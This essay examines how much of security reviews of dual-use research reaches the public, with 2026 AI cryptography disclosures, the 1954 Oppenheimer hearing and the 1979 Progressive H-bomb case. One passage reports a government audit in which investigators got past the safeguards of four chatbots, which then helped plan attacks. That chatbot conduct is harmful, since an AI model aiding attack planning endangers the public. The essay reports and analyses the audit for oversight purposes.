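# Public Visibility of Security Reviews of Dual-Use AI Research

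## What a security review is and which parts can be public

Dual-use research can be used for both good and harm. For example, a study of how a virus spreads between animals may help both vaccine makers and someone who wants to start an outbreak. A security review is an assessment of whether publishing research, releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model or giving a person access would create a security risk. Governments have reviewed nuclear research in this way since the 1940s, and reviews of cryptography and virology came later. AI developers now review their own models, sometimes with help from outside evaluators or a government agency. People have disagreed throughout about how much of these reviews the public should see.

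If a developer finds in testing that its model may help attackers, who learns whether anyone reviewed the finding, under what rules, and with what result? A case of this kind arose on 2 December 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, issued a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity bodies. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), AI companies had told the government of new findings that bear on the safety of some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms, and according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026), it did not say whether the disclosures went beyond discoveries already public.

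On Saturday 5 December, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact timelines of discovery.

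Anthropic handled another discovery differently that week. On 30 November it announced that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical method for attacking the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards. It had already given the results to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of independent cryptographers. It then published them. The group could therefore tell the public, as Sabin reports, that the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Outsiders cannot make such an estimate for the weaknesses that the two companies reported privately. Until 5 December, readers could not tell which discovery the agencies meant.

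### What reviewers examine, and the layers of a review

The usual security review of a person is for a clearance. Officials look into someone's history, finances and associations and decide whether he or she may see classified information. A reviewer of a publication reads a manuscript and may ask the author to cut parts of it, delay it or drop it. A review of a model mostly tests what the system can do and how well its safeguards hold. Openness carries different risks in each case. Disclosing a clearance file exposes someone's private life. Nobody can recall a paper once copies circulate, but a developer can release a model gradually and tighten its safeguards later, as long as it has not given out copies of the model.

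Any of these reviews has six layers, meaning parts that someone can publish or withhold separately:

- The rules. Example: a developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them.
- The fact that a review took place. Example: the announcement of 2 December, which revealed that companies had reported discoveries and little else.
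- The reviewers. Example: the name of the group that read Anthropic's lattice results in advance.
- The evidence. Example: the prompts with which a tester got a chatbot to help plan an attack.
- The findings, with their reasons. Example: a conclusion that the plan was largely viable, and why.
- Any dissent. Example: a developer's objection that the testers ran too few trials.

The examples of evidence, findings and dissent come from an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of the US Congress. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, in which investigators got past each platform's safeguards and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO published that result and answered the developers' objections, but it withheld the prompts and methods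 and did not identify individual platforms in its detailed findings. OpenAI asked where details in the plans had originated, because the investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience. GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information an attacker could use. Readers who cannot see the prompts have little basis for judging how much the chatbot contributed.

### Four levels of disclosure

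*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) distinguishes four levels at which findings can reach the public. The levels are meant for embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, but they also fit other reviews.

| Level | What the public gets | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No information, though developers may agree to a review more readily | No public pressure on the developer to fix a serious problem |
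| A statement that a review occurred | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | A false sense of security, if readers take participation for a good result |
| A summary | Scope, main findings, recommendations, the access evaluators had and the limits they met | Conclusions that readers cannot check; pressure to leave out, say, a near miss that caused no harm |
| A detailed report | Methods, specific findings, supporting evidence and open questions | Exposure of vulnerabilities or proprietary details; slower publication; redactions that remove what readers need |

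What the public learns from a review depends heavily on who has editorial control, the power to decide what the published report says. A developer may have lesser rights, such as a chance to correct factual errors or to request redactions, the removal of passages before others may read the document. Charnock and colleagues, who favour detailed reports, also discuss an exit clause, under which the developer could block the findings and leave the public with only the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause may persuade a hesitant company to take part, but it also lets the company reduce a promised report to those basic facts when the findings are bad. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes his own four-level ladder for research claims and pairs it with a procedure for ruling on dangerous information, since someone has to decide where on the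 ladder a finding belongs.

### Grounds for secrecy

An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. Security reviews routinely produce such information, since a convincing demonstration that a safeguard fails comes close to instructions for defeating it. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system "could be sensitive to share". This argument for secrecy applies most strongly to a review's evidence and hardly at all to its rules. It can also apply to the fact that a review found something, because a rival who learns that a weakness exists knows that a search for it can succeed. When OpenAI and Anthropic assured the public that the government's post-quantum standards (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers) were unaffected, they told defenders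 which encryption to move to, but they also slightly narrowed the search for everyone else.

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people with a security clearance. A reviewer who relies on it is not allowed to publish it, even if she thinks publication would be harmless, and the person or company under review may be unable to read the case against them. An official decides what to classify, so a document's classification need not match how dangerous its contents are. Hazardous information can be unclassified, and a document can stay classified after newspapers have printed its contents.

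Trade secrets are a separate concern, and a legitimate one. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work inside a company are likely to come across sensitive intellectual property, sometimes by accident. Incident reports or board minutes may also become open to legally compelled disclosure once a developer has shared them. But Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) observe in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that industry has long used intellectual property as an argument against openness in computer security too. Someone who sees only the redacted version of a review can't tell whether a missing passage described a proprietary method or something embarrassing to the company.

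Reviewers and witnesses may also speak less freely if they expect publication. Charnock and colleagues warn that the mere presence of outside evaluators at an AI company might lead employees to censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators cannot observe. The need for candour better justifies withholding names, interview notes and drafts than withholding the final reasons, which a reviewer can write for publication.

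Privacy matters most in clearance cases. Publishing a file on someone's debts, health, friendships and politics can ruin that person whatever the verdict. But the privacy interest belongs to the person under review, who may prefer an open hearing. If the reviewing body cites privacy against that person's wishes, it is probably protecting something else.

### Grounds for publicity

The best-developed argument for openness is that it corrects errors. Hall and colleagues cite the programmers' maxim "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and use anonymised data as an example. Companies and governments once thought they could publish large datasets if they removed identifying details. Researchers then re-identified people in data that AOL and Netflix had released, and organisations now seem less willing to publish such files. Keeping the data secret would have protected those users better,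 but people would have continued to believe that removing identifying details was enough.

Publication does not guarantee outside scrutiny, which requires people with the time and access to carry it out. In a pilot sample of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attack test of its central claim. With one coder and ten papers, the true rate could be as high as about 28%, so the pilot supports only the conclusion that such checks are uncommon.

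Publicity can also deter abuse. Anyone who can withhold a paper can use that power to suppress criticism. Hall and colleagues report that AI developers have targeted researchers over their work and that some researchers were told to redact parts of their findings. Publishing the reason for each redaction would at least let the researcher contest it.

Their argument about public trust does not require ordinary people to understand the technology. Most computer users could not evaluate an encryption system, but they rely on standards and tests that specialists are free to inspect. The same reasoning applies to a review of an AI model, provided that specialists have something to inspect, because merely announcing that a review occurred gives the public no basis for trust.

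Equal treatment depends on published rules and reasons, because without them a company under review cannot compare its case with a competitor's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework a score of 50% for sharing evaluation results. That developer aims to inform the authorities when a model reaches a critical capability that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it decides what to include and does not commit to publishing evaluation reports. Under such a rule, two similar findings could lead to very different disclosures, and outsiders would not know.

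Other developers and evaluators can also learn from a review if it explains how the reviewers found a weakness. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), internal test results help outside evaluators interpret their own findings and verify a company's safety claims, but sharing them increases information-security risk. Some of this learning is possible even if reviews are shared only with vetted readers.

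### Why the balance differs between fields

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers or defenders more. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and accountability, so their answer is one factor in deciding whether to publish.

Publication helps attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. They reject the argument that another laboratory will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Attackers must also be able to read the work, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, so those who gain most are in a middle range, able to apply a result but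 not to discover it. A scientific insight is most useful to strong actors, while working code or a trained model helps weaker ones.

Defenders, too, gain from publication only if they lacked the knowledge and can use it. Publication must also bring more people to work on a solution, an effective solution must be possible, and the cost of spreading it must be bearable.

Software flaws meet these conditions unusually well, since programmers can often write a fix within weeks and distribute it automatically. Publishing how to make a virus has much less defensive benefit if the virus resists vaccines, as some do. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Nuclear engineering meets the conditions least well, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone design a bomb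 shelter.

After OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2, critics borrowed arguments for openness from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these arguments applied to AI. For example, criminals had recently imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from recognising each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned from the general properties of the two fields, with examples from 2020, so their conclusion does not settle any individual case.

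The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 fall somewhere between software and locks in how easily they can be fixed. Replacement standards have existed since 2024, but installing them is slow. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, and some equipment keeps its built-in encryption for its whole working life. Meanwhile adversaries are storing encrypted data to read later, and no upgrade will protect what they have already copied. Publishing only a warning therefore looks reasonable, because it helps defenders at once without revealing a method that would help attackers for years. The doubt is about counterfactual possession, meaning whether rivals would have the method anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. If a rival is close to the same discovery, withholding the method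 delays attacks only a little, and outsiders cannot judge how close a rival might be because the timelines are secret too.

### Security by obscurity

A principle of computer security, dating to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military cryptography, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. In practice, designers confine the secret to a key, which users can change if it leaks. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a design makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on this because obscurity breeds false confidence and keeps away the people who would find the flaws. The principle does not require immediate publication of everything, and security researchers commonly warn a product's maker first and the public after a delay.

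Kerckhoffs's principle applies only partly to AI. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, so publishing the design alone reveals little, and publishing the data may create legal and ethical risks. Published metrics are also easier to game, which is a serious problem for security reviews because a developer who knows the exact test questions could train a model to pass them. Detection tools have a similar weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how the team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, used a detector to filter the model's output and found the remaining articles harder to detect. The principle therefore gives good support for publishing the rules of a review and the reasons for its result, but much weaker support for publishing the test questions.

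### Questions for each case

The same four questions apply to the history of any review. What was hidden at each layer? Who decided to hide it, and did they stand to gain from silence? What came out anyway, whether through a leak, a court or independent work? Did the feared harm then occur, or did publicity expose a mistake that secrecy had protected? OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the government and then withheld the methods for the weaknesses they reported. When the companies spoke on 5 December, it was not publicly known whether anyone else had found those weaknesses.

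## The Oppenheimer security hearing of 1954

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that built the first atomic bombs. After the war he advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of the American nuclear programme, and from 1947 to 1952 he chaired its General Advisory Committee of scientists. In the spring of 1954 a three-man board met in private to consider whether he should keep his clearance for information restricted under the Atomic Energy Act. The AEC assured the witnesses that their testimony would stay confidential, but it published the transcript in June, before it had ruled on the case.

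### The charges

Much of the hostility to Oppenheimer came from a dispute over the hydrogen bomb, which promised to be far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, his committee advised against building it. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, and physicists found a workable design the following year. Lewis Strauss, who had pressed for the bomb as a member of the AEC, became its chairman in 1953.

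That November William Borden, a former chief of staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Officials had already known much of Borden's material when they cleared Oppenheimer in earlier years. According to Polenberg's annotated edition of the hearing, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002), the Eisenhower administration acted mainly because it feared that Senator Joseph McCarthy would attack it if it did nothing. Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secret information on 3 December. On 21 December Strauss and the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, showed Oppenheimer a draft of the charges and gave him a day to decide whether to let his consultancy end quietly or contest the suspension. He asked for a hearing because leaving quietly would have meant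 conceding that he was unworthy of trust.

Of the 24 items in the letter of charges against Oppenheimer, 23 concerned his communist and left-wing ties between 1938 and 1946, and the last concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The most damaging item was the Chevalier incident. Early in 1943 Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at Berkeley, told Oppenheimer that an acquaintance could get information about atomic research to the Russians. Oppenheimer rejected the idea but did not report it for months. When he did, he told an Army counterintelligence officer a partly false story, in which the acquaintance had approached three people on the project through intermediaries.

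Oppenheimer's sympathisers saw a closed hearing as a protection, since McCarthy was then browbeating witnesses on television. The *New York Herald Tribune* predicted that the AEC's board would be completely fair.

### Secrecy inside the hearing room

The hearing ran from 12 April to 6 May. Gordon Gray, the board's chairman, called the proceedings "strictly confidential". He also told each witness that the AEC "will initiate no releases about these proceedings", according to the *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954) of the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter.

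Oppenheimer and his lawyers went to the press first, giving the charges and his reply to James Reston, whose article appeared in the *New York Times* on 13 April. Both documents dated from before the hearing and contained no testimony, but the public learned from the article that a review was under way and could read the charges and the reply together. Gray's board heard evidence for more than three further weeks, and newspapers published none of that evidence until June.

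Before the hearing began, Gray and his two colleagues, the industrialist Thomas Morgan and the chemist Ward Evans, spent a week reading the secret files that the FBI and other agencies had compiled on Oppenheimer. Roger Robb, the lawyer the AEC had hired to present the case against him, sat with them as they read. Oppenheimer's lead lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked to see the files, or at least to meet the board and respond in general terms to whatever troubled it. The AEC refused both requests. Polenberg points out that the files contained a good deal of unsubstantiated material and that Robb had a week to put his own interpretation on it.

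The defence lawyers had no clearance either, and Garrison was partly responsible for this. In January the AEC offered to speed up his application. He wanted two colleagues cleared as well, because he thought it unworkable for one member of the team to hide documents from the others, and when the AEC balked he withdrew. He changed his mind on 26 March, too late for the AEC to finish the process before the hearing. As a result, Gray sent Oppenheimer's lawyers out of the room four times, and they never saw any part of the file that remained classified.

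Robb cross-examined Oppenheimer about the 1943 interview with a transcript in front of him, while Oppenheimer had only his memory. Oppenheimer admitted at once that he had lied. Asked why, he said, "Because I was an idiot." Robb then treated details that Oppenheimer had forgotten in the intervening decade as further deceptions. On another occasion Robb asked whether something he had just read aloud refreshed Oppenheimer's memory, and Oppenheimer answered that on the whole it confused him. Garrison gave Robb a list of his witnesses in advance, but Robb declined to name his own unless the board ordered him to. With the same documents, the defence could have prepared Oppenheimer for the questions and put the interview in context, although they would not have undone his lie about Chevalier.

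From 1 January 1954, the FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and followed him on his travels. It reported his discussions with his lawyers to Strauss, who passed the information to Robb. The historian Gregg Herken writes in the *Notes for Chapter Seventeen* of Brotherhood of the Bomb that the FBI evidently also had an informant at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Oppenheimer worked.

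The agent in charge in Newark questioned whether the wiretap was proper, because talks between lawyer and client are confidential. His superiors replied that no criminal case was pending and that Oppenheimer might flee the country. On 7 April the agent reported that the tap had yielded "absolutely no information of security interest" and dealt mainly with Oppenheimer's lawyers and potential witnesses. Strauss asked the FBI to continue anyway, and on 13 April, the second day of the hearing, he called the tap most helpful.

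Little of this secrecy protected weapons. There was a good reason to keep uncleared lawyers away from testimony about bomb design, but it did not apply to old reports on Oppenheimer's friends and politics. The FBI could object, however, that opening its files might expose informants. There was no security reason for the wiretaps on his defence, as the Newark agent had found.

### The board's findings reach the press

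On 27 May the board voted two to one to recommend that the AEC not restore Oppenheimer's clearance. Gray and Morgan called him a loyal citizen who had been unusually discreet about vital secrets. But they found that his conduct and associations showed a serious disregard for the security system, that he was open to influence, and that he had been less than candid in several instances. They also found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about his future participation in weapons work.

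The testimony heavily favoured Oppenheimer. By the Federation of American Scientists' count, 36 of the 38 witnesses other than Oppenheimer and his wife affirmed his loyalty, and only Borden directly accused him of disloyalty. A press summary cited in the Federation's newsletter counted 30 of them as saying he was no security risk and five as saying he was. But the board was applying a much stricter test than loyalty, as the testimony of General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, shows. Groves said he would be amazed if Oppenheimer had ever consciously committed a disloyal act. But he read the Atomic Energy Act as barring anyone who might be a danger, even if the chance was only 5% or 10%, so he would not have cleared Oppenheimer in 1954. In practice, therefore, Oppenheimer had to prove to the board that he was not a risk.

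Evans dissented, arguing that the AEC had most of the same information when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, and that Oppenheimer was less of a risk in 1954 than he had been then. He said that denying clearance would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country". Readers of the published dissent could not have known that Evans had help writing it. According to Polenberg, his draft was so weak that Robb, the lawyer who had argued the case against Oppenheimer, rewrote it, which may explain why the final text had more rhetoric than facts.

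Garrison gave the press both reports and his own letter defending Oppenheimer on 1 June. One of his associates attached a memorandum that pointed reporters to the passages most favourable to Oppenheimer. The public could now read the findings, the reasons and the dissent, but none of the evidence.

Scientists began to protest within days. At Los Alamos, 282 people signed a petition in a single day, and the total reached 492, more than half of the scientific staff. The council of the American Physical Society warned on 12 June that advisers who fear a later inquiry may offer advice that is "politically safe rather than technically valid". The protests began before anyone outside the case could read the testimony, because the board had said openly in its published findings that a loyal man's attitude to a weapons programme counted against him.

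### The mislaid summary and the vote to publish

Garrison's release infuriated Strauss, who expected the defence to follow it with flattering extracts from the transcript. An Energy Department history reposted by Breaking Energy traces his warning of a selective release to the FBI's wiretaps. Strauss also knew from FBI reports that the defence lawyers feared publication of the entire transcript, but Gray's promise to the witnesses stood in the way of publishing it.

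On Friday 11 June, Commissioner Eugene Zuckert took the train home to Connecticut with a 241-page staff summary of the case that included extracts from the testimony. The next morning he realised that he had left it under his seat. The commissioners held an emergency meeting that night. Strauss argued that the AEC should publish the testimony as quickly as possible because parts of it might now turn up in the newspapers. Two commissioners objected because of the promise of confidentiality. The meeting adjourned at midnight, and 45 minutes later the FBI learned that the papers were safe. The train had gone on to Boston, where an attendant had found the package at six in the morning and taken it to the lost-property office.

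By the time the commissioners met again on Monday 14 June, an AEC official had brought the summary back to Washington. They voted four to one to publish the transcript, with the physicist Henry Smyth voting against.

The public heard conflicting explanations that week for the transcript's release. Representative Hinshaw of California said that the AEC had decided to publish only after Zuckert lost the papers. United Press quoted informed sources who denied it. In its own statement, the AEC noted that Oppenheimer's lawyers had already issued some of the documents, and it said that releasing the transcript would "best serve the public interest". The chronology supports the denial, because Strauss already wanted to publish before the loss and the decisive vote came after the danger had passed. The loss did, however, bring the commissioners together and give Strauss an urgent argument.

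Gray's wording left the AEC a technical defence, because it promised only that the AEC would not initiate releases, and Garrison had released documents first. But Gray had given the assurance to the witnesses, and they had released nothing. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the AEC had consulted the witnesses, but by Polenberg's account it only notified those it could reach. After the vote, Nichols and two colleagues spent most of Monday and Tuesday telephoning witnesses to tell them that their testimony was about to be published. Representatives Durham and Price, who sat on the congressional atomic energy committee, objected that if the AEC meant to publish the record, it should have held the hearing in public. The witnesses could then at least have chosen their words for a public audience.

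The Government Printing Office typeset the transcript of about 750,000 words and had it ready by six o'clock on Tuesday evening, as a book of 992 pages in small print. Asterisks marked where the AEC had cut classified passages. The defence learned of the plan to publish at noon that day and responded by giving the press its two written briefs. Garrison complained that no newspaper could print so long a transcript, so the public would see only fragments out of context. His complaint was reasonable, although he had himself directed reporters to selected passages two weeks earlier.

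### The AEC's decision

On 12 June, while the printers were at work, Nichols sent the AEC commissioners a confidential recommendation against Oppenheimer that the defence had not seen. He no longer treated Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb as a reason to deny clearance. According to Polenberg, he and Robb still blamed Oppenheimer for that advice but feared that condemning a man for an honest technical opinion would alienate scientists. Nichols concentrated instead on Oppenheimer's truthfulness and raised points that were in neither the original charges nor the board's report. On the hydrogen bomb, he argued that Oppenheimer had falsely claimed to have opposed only a crash programme.

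Oppenheimer's lawyers could not answer Nichols's letter. On 3 June the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had refused them oral argument and allowed only a written brief, due on 7 June, five days before Nichols finished the letter. Commissioner Joseph Campbell thought that allowing even the brief departed from procedure, and said so in a concurring opinion issued with the AEC's decision. He also quoted from Nichols's letter there, but by then a reply could no longer affect the outcome.

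On 29 June, a day before Oppenheimer's contract expired, the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) announced that it had voted four to one to deny him access to restricted data. Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell signed the majority opinion, which relied on "fundamental defects" in his character and on his associations. In a separate statement in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Zuckert (1954) wrote that he had considered the evidence as a whole and treated no single factor as decisive. Thomas Murray went further than the rest of the majority and called Oppenheimer disloyal.

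Smyth, who had voted against publishing the transcript, also cast the only vote for clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission printed his dissent. He gave most weight to the lack of any sign that Oppenheimer had ever divulged a secret. Investigators had gone over the past 15 years of Oppenheimer's life and had kept him under surveillance for much of the last 11, with help, Smyth added, from "powerful personal enemies". In response to the complaint that all this was old material, the majority wrote that no board had ever weighed the accusations on the basis of sworn testimony, and that the hearings had brought out significant information that even Oppenheimer's character witnesses presumably had not known.

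The published opinions let outsiders see how the reasoning changed between the board and the AEC. The board had found Oppenheimer loyal but his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. A month later, the AEC majority based its decision on his character, and one commissioner considered him disloyal. From the votes alone, outsiders would have assumed that the AEC had simply agreed with its board.

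### What publication exposed, and whom it hurt

Readers drew opposite lessons from the same 992-page transcript. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954) found "ample evidence" in it to explain the board's decision. In one exchange that Time reprinted, Robb read out a statement Oppenheimer had endorsed in 1949, that a super bomb "should never be produced", and Oppenheimer conceded that it opposed the whole programme. The Federation of American Scientists chose passages from Groves and other witnesses who vouched for Oppenheimer. An essay in *Partisan Review*, also titled *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954), concentrated on procedure. It concluded that Robb had acted as a prosecutor, seeking only testimony that would discredit the defence, and that the arrangements gave the AEC a large advantage.

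Publishing the transcript quickly revealed some of the unfairness. Anyone who bought it could read how the chairman had sent the defence lawyers out and how Robb had questioned a witness who lacked the documents. The worst abuses happened elsewhere and could not have appeared in the transcript. Strauss was receiving reports on Oppenheimer's talks with his lawyers, and Robb later rewrote the dissent. Those facts emerged from government records that historians obtained over the following decades. Polenberg first read the FBI file in the late 1970s.

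Both sides used selective publicity. Garrison released the full text of the findings, including those against his client, and added a guide to the best parts. Strauss released nearly all the testimony but none of the surveillance reports. His version was much longer and looked complete, which made its omissions harder to notice. He chose to publish after the board had ruled against Oppenheimer but before the AEC had decided. He also had information about his opponents' fears that he should never have had. The June release is therefore better evidence of publicity as a weapon than of openness. It later helped critics of the hearing, which Strauss had not intended.

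Publication of the transcript harmed Oppenheimer in ways that had little to do with security. It included Robb's repeated questions about a night in 1943 that Oppenheimer, already married, had spent with a former fiancée who was a Communist. It also named friends and former students whose politics Oppenheimer had described in the belief that the record would stay secret. At one point he had asked Robb whether the list of names was long enough. Oppenheimer kept his post in Princeton but never again helped make government policy. The people he had named suffered too, and nobody had asked them whether they objected to publication.

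The physicist Edward Teller, the best-known advocate of the hydrogen bomb, told the board that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands "which I understand better, and therefore trust more". He testified under a promise of confidentiality, and many of his colleagues shunned him after reading his testimony. Some also resented the members of Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley who had testified against Oppenheimer. Witnesses should know before they testify whether the public will read what they say. This does not mean that the AEC should have kept such testimony secret forever, since Teller's view carried weight in a decision about another man's career.

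The board was judging a person, which limits the comparison with reviews of research. It had to rely on memory, reputation and old files to establish who had lied about a 1943 conversation, because nobody could repeat the conversation as another laboratory can repeat an experiment. The charge about the hydrogen bomb comes closest to a review of research, because it required the board to consider whether Oppenheimer had given his technical advice in good faith.

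### The full transcript of 2014

The classified passages stayed out of the public record for 60 years, partly through neglect. According to the Nuclear Museum, the National Archives had declassified some volumes, while others stalled in the process or went missing after someone miscategorised them. The historian Alex Wellerstein requested the classified volumes under the Freedom of Information Act in 2009. Three years later the Archives sent them for review to the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's weapons work. The department put the full text online in October 2014. Its *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts* page has all 19 volumes and a separate record of what the AEC deleted in 1954, so readers can check each cut.

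Some of the cuts look trivial now. The physicist Isidor Rabi, exasperated, had told the board what Oppenheimer's work had given the country. In the 1954 edition, he mentions the atomic bomb, asterisks follow, and he then asks whether the board wanted mermaids as well. The remark makes much better sense with the missing words, which referred to "Super bombs", the hydrogen weapons whose slow development was one of the charges against Oppenheimer.

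Other restored passages bear on whether the 1949 advice was reasonable. On his blog Nuclear Secrecy, Wellerstein explains that the design favoured in 1949 seemed unlikely to work and would have needed large amounts of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. Reactors making tritium would have produced less plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. Gordon Dean, who chaired the AEC from 1950 to 1953, discussed this trade-off in testimony that the public could not read in full until 2014. The AEC had grounds for secrecy, since figures on plutonium production would have interested Soviet planners. But the deletions also removed part of the technical case for Oppenheimer's position while the AEC was inviting the public to judge him.

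It is unclear how much difference declassifying the full transcript made. East Carolina University's *New Evidence in the Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer* quotes a *New York Times* report in which scholars said that the material contained "no damning evidence against him" and tended to exonerate him. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*, Steven Aftergood doubted that the new text would change the accepted understanding of the case. His doubt seems justified, because the restored passages strengthen a defence that readers could already find in the 1954 edition, which included Oppenheimer's doubts that the bomb would work and the testimony of eminent scientists on his behalf.

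### The order of 2022

On 16 December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the Secretary of Energy, vacated the AEC's decision. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (Department of Energy, 2022), she described "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations" and said that more evidence of bias and unfairness had come to light over the years.

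The order is narrower than many newspaper readers may have supposed. Granholm found that the AEC had failed to follow its own rules and that the failures were material to the fairness of the proceeding. She declined to decide whether Oppenheimer should have had a clearance. She reasoned that this judgment depends on the credibility of witnesses and is best made at the time, and that her department could not make it 70 years later. She also did not find the charges false or restore the clearance.

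The historian Barton Bernstein criticised her for passing over evidence that Oppenheimer had once belonged to the Communist Party. If that evidence is sound, it matters a good deal to whether he told investigators the truth. It matters less to the order, because the AEC's fair-hearing rules applied to Oppenheimer whether or not he had been a member.

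## The hydrogen-bomb article case of 1979

The Atomic Energy Act limits what people can publish even if they have never held a security clearance. In March 1979 a federal judge relied on it to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The author, freelance journalist Howard Morland, said that everything in it came from public sources. The order lasted about six months, until a newspaper printed similar material and the government dropped the case.

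### The "born secret" rule

Information about nuclear weapons is secret from the start, whereas most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) quoted the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data, which covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material they need, or on the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified. Since the definition does not mention who produced the data, lawyers call such information "born secret". On this reading, a physicist who worked out a weapon design at home would create Restricted Data even if she had never seen a government document.

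The Act forbids disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. It also lets the government ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance. Such an order is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War.

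### From the magazine to the court

Morland had a degree in economics and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he read what he could find, toured weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission and interviewed employees, usually telling them who he was and what he wanted. Some of them may have accidentally revealed classified ideas. He and his editors hoped that explaining the weapons would encourage public debate about them and show that the secrecy did not work. In October 1978, a congressman had sent the department a list of Morland's questions about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions.

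The magazine sent drafts to outside readers. One draft reached George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who urged the editors not to publish and then passed his copy to the department. On 27 February 1979 the editors sent the department the article themselves. According to Warren's findings of fact, the managing editor asked the department in a covering letter to verify the article's technical accuracy. The department could not answer safely, because correcting errors would improve the article and reporting none would vouch for the whole text.

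Two senior officials decided that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data. On 2 March one of them, Duane Sewell, told the editors that the department objected only to those portions and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine's lawyer replied on 7 March that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order. The government sued the next day. The only federal judge in the district was a friend of the magazine and stepped aside, so the case went to Judge Robert Warren in Milwaukee, who issued a temporary order on 9 March.

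### Evidence the defendants could not see

Warren held one hearing in public and another in private (in camera). The evidence consisted of affidavits (sworn written statements), and he read the most important ones in private too. Some filings had a public version and a secret one.

The magazine's lawyers accepted clearances to read the secret evidence and attend the closed hearing. Morland and the editors refused clearances because they would have had to sign agreements restricting what they could later write. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the magazine's own selection from the affidavits, records that two experts, Richtmyer and Schwartz, also refused clearance on principle. The magazine's lawyers were in a better position than Oppenheimer's, who had never seen the classified files, but they could not tell their clients what the government's witnesses had said.

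This weakened the magazine's main defence, that every idea in the article was already public. Morland knew where he had found each idea, but his lawyers could not show him a secret affidavit and ask which library book they could cite against it.

Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, said in a sworn statement for the government that the manuscript's concepts were not in the public literature and that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them. But Theodore Postol, who worked at the Energy Department's Argonne laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive them from an encyclopedia article. The defence had no witness who had designed nuclear weapons until Ray Kidder of the Livermore weapons laboratory came forward to dispute the government's claims.

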